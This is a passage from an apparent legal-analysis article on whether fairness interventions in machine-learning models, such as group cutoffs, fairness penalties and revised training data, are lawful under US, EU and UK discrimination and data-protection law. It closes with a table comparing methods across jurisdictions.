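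Lohaus and colleagues regard their two-headed network as disparate treatment because it sets cutoffs by predicted gender. Networks trained with a fairness penalty made nearly the same decisions as the two-headed network, so Lohaus and colleagues argue that the law should judge the two alike, and that many group-blind methods are probably unlawful in the US.

This argument is persuasive for a network that can detect gender almost perfectly. A law that banned the two-headed version but allowed the same model with its heads merged would reward hiding the use of gender. The argument is less persuasive for models whose inputs barely reveal the attribute, since those can't apply a separate cutoff to each group. Judging the methods alike doesn't settle whether they are lawful. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that both are unlawful, while Kim's reasoning could support the view that at least some of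 them are lawful.

### When equal scores don't mean equal applicants

Critics usually object that group cutoffs give different decisions to two people with the same score. In a disparate-treatment case, courts often ask whether the person who was treated better was "similarly situated", meaning alike in the ways that matter for the decision. People with the same score may not be alike in those ways if the score is biased.

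Suppose a lender's model is accurate for group A but underestimates the chance of repayment in group B by five percentage points. An applicant from A with a score of 0.60 and an applicant from B with a score of 0.55 then both have a 60% chance of repaying, so cutoffs of 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B require the same chance of repayment from everyone. Using the same cutoff of 0.60 for both groups would reject an applicant from B with a score of 0.57, who has a 62% chance of repaying, and accept a riskier applicant from A with a 60% chance.

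This reply works only if the lender can show the error with repayment data and chooses cutoffs that correct for it. A lender that picked the same cutoffs to equalise acceptance rates would need another justification. There may also be a remedy that doesn't use the attribute in the forward pass. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could avoid much of its bias by predicting illness instead of cost, without using race as an input. The reply probably fails for employment tests, since the 1991 ban has no exception for correcting a biased score.

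### The European Union

EU law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. The law allows only narrow exceptions for direct discrimination based on race or sex.

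In Finland, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit after scoring him on characteristics that included his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Its scoring system gave women more points than men and Swedish speakers more than Finnish speakers. Because these points were visible, the country's discrimination tribunal could find in 2018 that he would have got the credit as a woman or a Swedish speaker, and it prohibited the practice.

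Lohaus and colleagues write that the EU allows more latitude than the US for measures that correct indirect discrimination. In hiring, however, the EU allows little room for such measures, known as positive action. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer women over equally qualified men, provided they consider each candidate individually (*Marschall*, 1997). In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured candidates of the under-represented sex who were sufficiently qualified but less qualified than their rivals. A lower cutoff for women similarly favours less qualified candidates, unless the employer can show that the scores understate women's qualifications.

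A 2004 EU directive made an exception that let insurers openly charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exception because, with no time limit, it contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the EU have had to charge men and women the same for new policies. The European Commission's guidelines still let insurers collect data on sex and use it to estimate their overall risk. Lindholm and colleagues' averaging method fits this arrangement well because the insurer uses sex to build the model but not to set an individual's price.

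The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts the use of sensitive attributes. It prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't on the list, so a developer can use them under the GDPR's ordinary rules for personal data. Inferring a sensitive attribute instead of collecting it doesn't avoid the prohibition. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is special-category data, and the same reasoning should apply to a model that infers ethnicity from names.

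The EU's AI Act created an exception that originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, moved the exception to a new article and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models, but kept the test of strict necessity. A developer must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't be enough. It must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

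Those conditions suit a penalty, a revised dataset or a one-off test, but fit poorly with a correction that uses every applicant's ethnicity, because the company would need new data for each decision and the correction would never end. A company has some basis for arguing that the permission covers routine use, because the Act describes bias correction as a matter of substantial public interest. The argument looks weak, though no court has decided the point. The GDPR separately restricts fully automated decisions based on special-category data. For consumer loans, a directive that applies from 20 November 2026 excludes such data from creditworthiness assessments.

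The ban on sharing is also a problem for outside auditors who need cases labelled by group. If the company holds ethnicity data only under the AI Act's permission, it probably can't give auditors that data, and would have to run the test itself or find another legal basis for sharing.

### The United Kingdom

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, as under EU law, an employer can't use good motives to justify direct discrimination by race or sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people of pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council never mentioned sex and meant no harm. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth build on cases like this in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) to argue that a model can discriminate directly through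 proxies. Their argument is a British and European counterpart to that of Lohaus and colleagues. But pensionable age matched sex exactly, and it is unclear how closely an imperfect proxy must match a protected attribute for its use to count as direct discrimination.

The Equality Act 2010 lets an employer favour a candidate from an under-represented group only over equally qualified candidates. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates as equal because all had passed an interview, then used protected characteristics to choose among them. The tribunal found that meeting a low pass mark did not make the candidates equally qualified.

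UK data law is clearer than the AI Act on routine use. Organisations may process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, but this permission excludes measures or decisions about a particular person. A bank could rely on it to measure a gap between ethnic groups, but not to choose an applicant's cutoff.

### How the rules apply to each method

The table assumes that the sensitive attribute is race or sex, and that the company has no valid affirmative action or positive action plan.

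| Method | US hiring | US credit | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group cutoffs or remapped scores | Banned for employment tests. **Unsettled:** whether every model score is a test | Barred in ordinary lending. **Unsettled:** cutoffs that only correct a proven error in the score | Usually direct discrimination. **Unsettled:** cutoffs that only correct a proven error |
| Fair message passing | Probably the same as adjusting scores, but untested | Probably barred | Probably direct discrimination. **Unsettled:** whether the AI Act permits ethnicity data in each decision, though probably not |
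| Penalty or adversary in training | **Unsettled:** *Hayden* supports it, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion opposes it | **Unsettled:** the attribute is not an input, but the developer's intent is on record | Data use allowed if strictly necessary in the EU. **Unsettled:** networks that infer the group |
| Revised training data | **Unsettled**, for the same reasons. Revising applicants' own data by group is closer to adjusting scores | **Unsettled**, with the same risk if the lender revises applicants' data | As for a penalty, unless the company also revises applicants' data by group |
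| Separate correction that doesn't read the attribute | **Unsettled:** everyone gets the same formula, but its purpose is to change group results | **Unsettled**, though lenders favour this design | Lower risk. **Unsettled:** corrections that rely on close proxies |
| Measuring the gap without changing decisions | Generally lawful | Generally lawful, but lenders often have to guess race | Lawful within data protection rules, with limits on sharing |
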